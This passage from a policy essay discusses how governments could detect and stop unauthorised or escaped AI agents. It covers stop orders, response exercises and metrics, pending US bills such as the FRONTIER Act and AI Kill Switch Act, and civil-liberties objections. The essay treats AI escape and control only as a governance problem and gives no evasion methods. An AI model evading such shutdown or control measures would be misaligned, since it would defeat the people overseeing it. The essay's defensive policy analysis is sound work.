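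The case might also stall inside the hospital. Its lawyers may worry about sharing logs that contain patients' names, and American health-privacy law allows up to 60 days to notify patients of a breach. The statute should let hospitals share technical traces at once, without the medical content.

CISA should have no power to switch off the hospital's own equipment without a doctor's agreement. In September, Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote on a bill requiring developers to install a "kill switch", raising a related worry. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he asked whether doctors would have to build one into software that analyses prescriptions. A stop order that names one agent and its operator largely avoids that problem.

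Tracing the agent depends on developers keeping identifiable records. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill, would ask the government's standards institute for guidelines on tracking agents and verifying who built them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill would not require developers to answer calls at night, so the two-hour deadline would still need a statute.

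### Measuring whether the allocation works

Officials should run exercises before a real case arises. Some should come without warning, and at least one a year should take place at a weekend. A referee could plant a harmless agent on a test network, send the first report to the wrong mailbox and time how long the report takes to reach the desk. The exercise should include a real hosting company, a judge and a foreign police force, because the three cases mostly stall at steps where one of them has to act.

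The most useful measurement is the time from the first notice to the first action that reduces the danger. Timing should start when anyone in government receives the notice, or the desk could improve its figures by registering cases late. The desk should also publish more than an average. If nine cases take 4 hours each and one takes 400, the mean is 43.6 hours and the median is 4. The mean wrongly suggests that the desk is always slow, while the median gives no sign of the case that went badly wrong.

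Another test is the share of cases that no lead agency has accepted. If 6 of 40 urgent cases are still unaccepted after 24 hours, the share is 15%. The desk is the default owner of those six, but it must not count itself as a lead agency when it calculates the share. The desk should record the lead's first action as well as its acceptance, because an agency could accept a case and then ignore it.

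These figures leave out deployments that nobody noticed. Ecologists face the same problem when they count fish, and their method gives a rough answer. Suppose that developers' reports reveal 30 unauthorised deployments in a year, that cloud companies' checks reveal 20, and that 12 appear in both. If the two sources work independently, the estimated total is

30 × 20 / 12 = 50.

Together they found 38 different cases, so about 12 went unnoticed. This estimate will be too low if the sources tend to find the same obvious cases. Small numbers also make it unstable, so a government should treat it as a warning, not a target.

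Judges provide a last check. If they overturn a third of the stop orders, officials are probably acting on weak evidence. If they overturn none in several years, either the officials are very careful or the judges are approving orders without scrutiny, and someone should read a sample of the files to find out which.

### Proposals in Congress and from Anthropic

Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim have proposed an AI Safety Board. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that an objection blocked Warner's AI safety bill in the Senate and that he intends to keep trying. A new board would improve an allocation only if it were entitled to receive reports and someone had the power to act on its findings.

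Warner's earlier bill, the Secure A.I. Development Act, lacks the second element. Developers would have to register frontier models and give the National Security Agency (NSA) the weights at least 21 days before release, or face fines of at least $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). But *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, explains that the NSA would then only share guidance to inform voluntary action by the company. Incident reports would also be voluntary, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). The bill could therefore penalise a developer for launching a model without filing, but would do little about a model that failed the tests.

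Obernolte and Trahan circulated the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June, before they turned to the narrower FRONTIER Act. The draft would require developers to publish their plans for catastrophic risks and undergo audits by organisations that the Commerce Department oversees. It would also override state laws on AI models for three years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). Developers would report accidents to CAISI, with penalties of $1 million per violation, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

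*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, describes the Act as a visibility bill backed by an emergency power. The bill would override state law only on transparency, audits and incident reports. That could still displace the reporting duties in California and New York, although state attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports.

Amodei's outline of November 2026 would go further than either. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details of its five principles:

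- risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, with reports of serious incidents;
- compulsory tests by agencies or licensed third parties, with a power for regulators to block training, release or internal use;
- outside evaluators inside every frontier company;
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successors, except for safety work;
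- limits on models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

| Proposal | Help with detection | Power to stop a model | What an allocation would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure A.I. Development Act | Registration and tests before release | None after a bad test result | A stop power and compulsory incident reports |
| Great American AI Act draft | Audits and incident reports | Mainly penalties | A quick response to an emergency |
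| FRONTIER Act | Broad incident reports, a register and licensed verifiers | Orders for up to 45 days, then 90 | Faster independent review, and orders to hosts |
| Amodei's outline | Reports, tests and evaluators, including for in-house models | Regulators could block training, release or internal use | Names, deadlines and review procedures |

Of the four, only the outline starts with nearly every stage of a model's life, but it is also the furthest from being law. Zvi doubts that risk reports or audits would have much force, because a company could satisfy the wording while missing the purpose. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that humans cannot control instead of slowing its development.

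None of the proposals deals properly with a stolen copy on a foreign server. The AI Kill Switch Act comes closer to handling an escaped agent. It would let Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). If Congress passed both this bill and the FRONTIER Act unchanged, two departments would have overlapping powers to order a stop, but the FRONTIER Act would forbid most stop orders made outside its own procedure.

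Quick agreement looks unlikely. Three senators were drafting a separate bill with a duty of care for developers and a power to block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the main dispute was over who would run the tests. The talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

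### Surveillance, speech and the power of the regulator

Customer checks at cloud companies could become a way of watching everyone who rents a computer. This is a strong objection to a central database of customers and models, but a weaker one to a search for a single stolen model, which resembles the requests about named suspects that American investigators send to banks. Even that search would include many innocent customers, so it should require a judge's approval except in an emergency, and the companies should delete the results for everyone who did not match.

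Free-speech law is a more serious obstacle in the United States than the bills' sponsors may hope. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. People can't read model weights as they can source code, but a developer who publishes weights could make a similar argument. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to go to court quickly and prove their case. If publishing weights counts as speech, a 45-day order without ordinary court review would be hard to defend. A 72-hour limit would be easier to defend, as would an order directed at an agent's conduct inside someone else's computers.

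Small companies fear that the large ones will write the rules. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that incumbents with large legal teams would use regulation to shut out newcomers. The fear is reasonable, since Amodei is proposing rules for his own industry. But most small companies would fall outside them. The FRONTIER Act reserves its independent verifiers for developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. The greater risk is that large companies will shape the details of the standards in their own favour. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups ask that the government, not the companies, set binding standards. The government will still need the companies' engineers to explain how their models work,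 so it should publish their advice and pay independent experts to challenge it.

Le Pogam also objects that Amodei spends pages on controlling AI and none on controlling the officials with the kill switch. The model allocation partly answers this by having an official order a stop, a separate tester examine the evidence and a judge review the order. The FRONTIER Act relies more heavily on one person, the Commerce Secretary, who would have to consult the under secretary for AI security but could ignore the advice, and would then hear the developer's complaint. A hostile government could also abuse the model allocation, for instance by issuing a new 72-hour order each time the old one expired. The statute should forbid a second order on the same facts, as the FRONTIER Act does for provisional orders, and make the government pay for losses when a judge finds that an official had no reasonable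 grounds.
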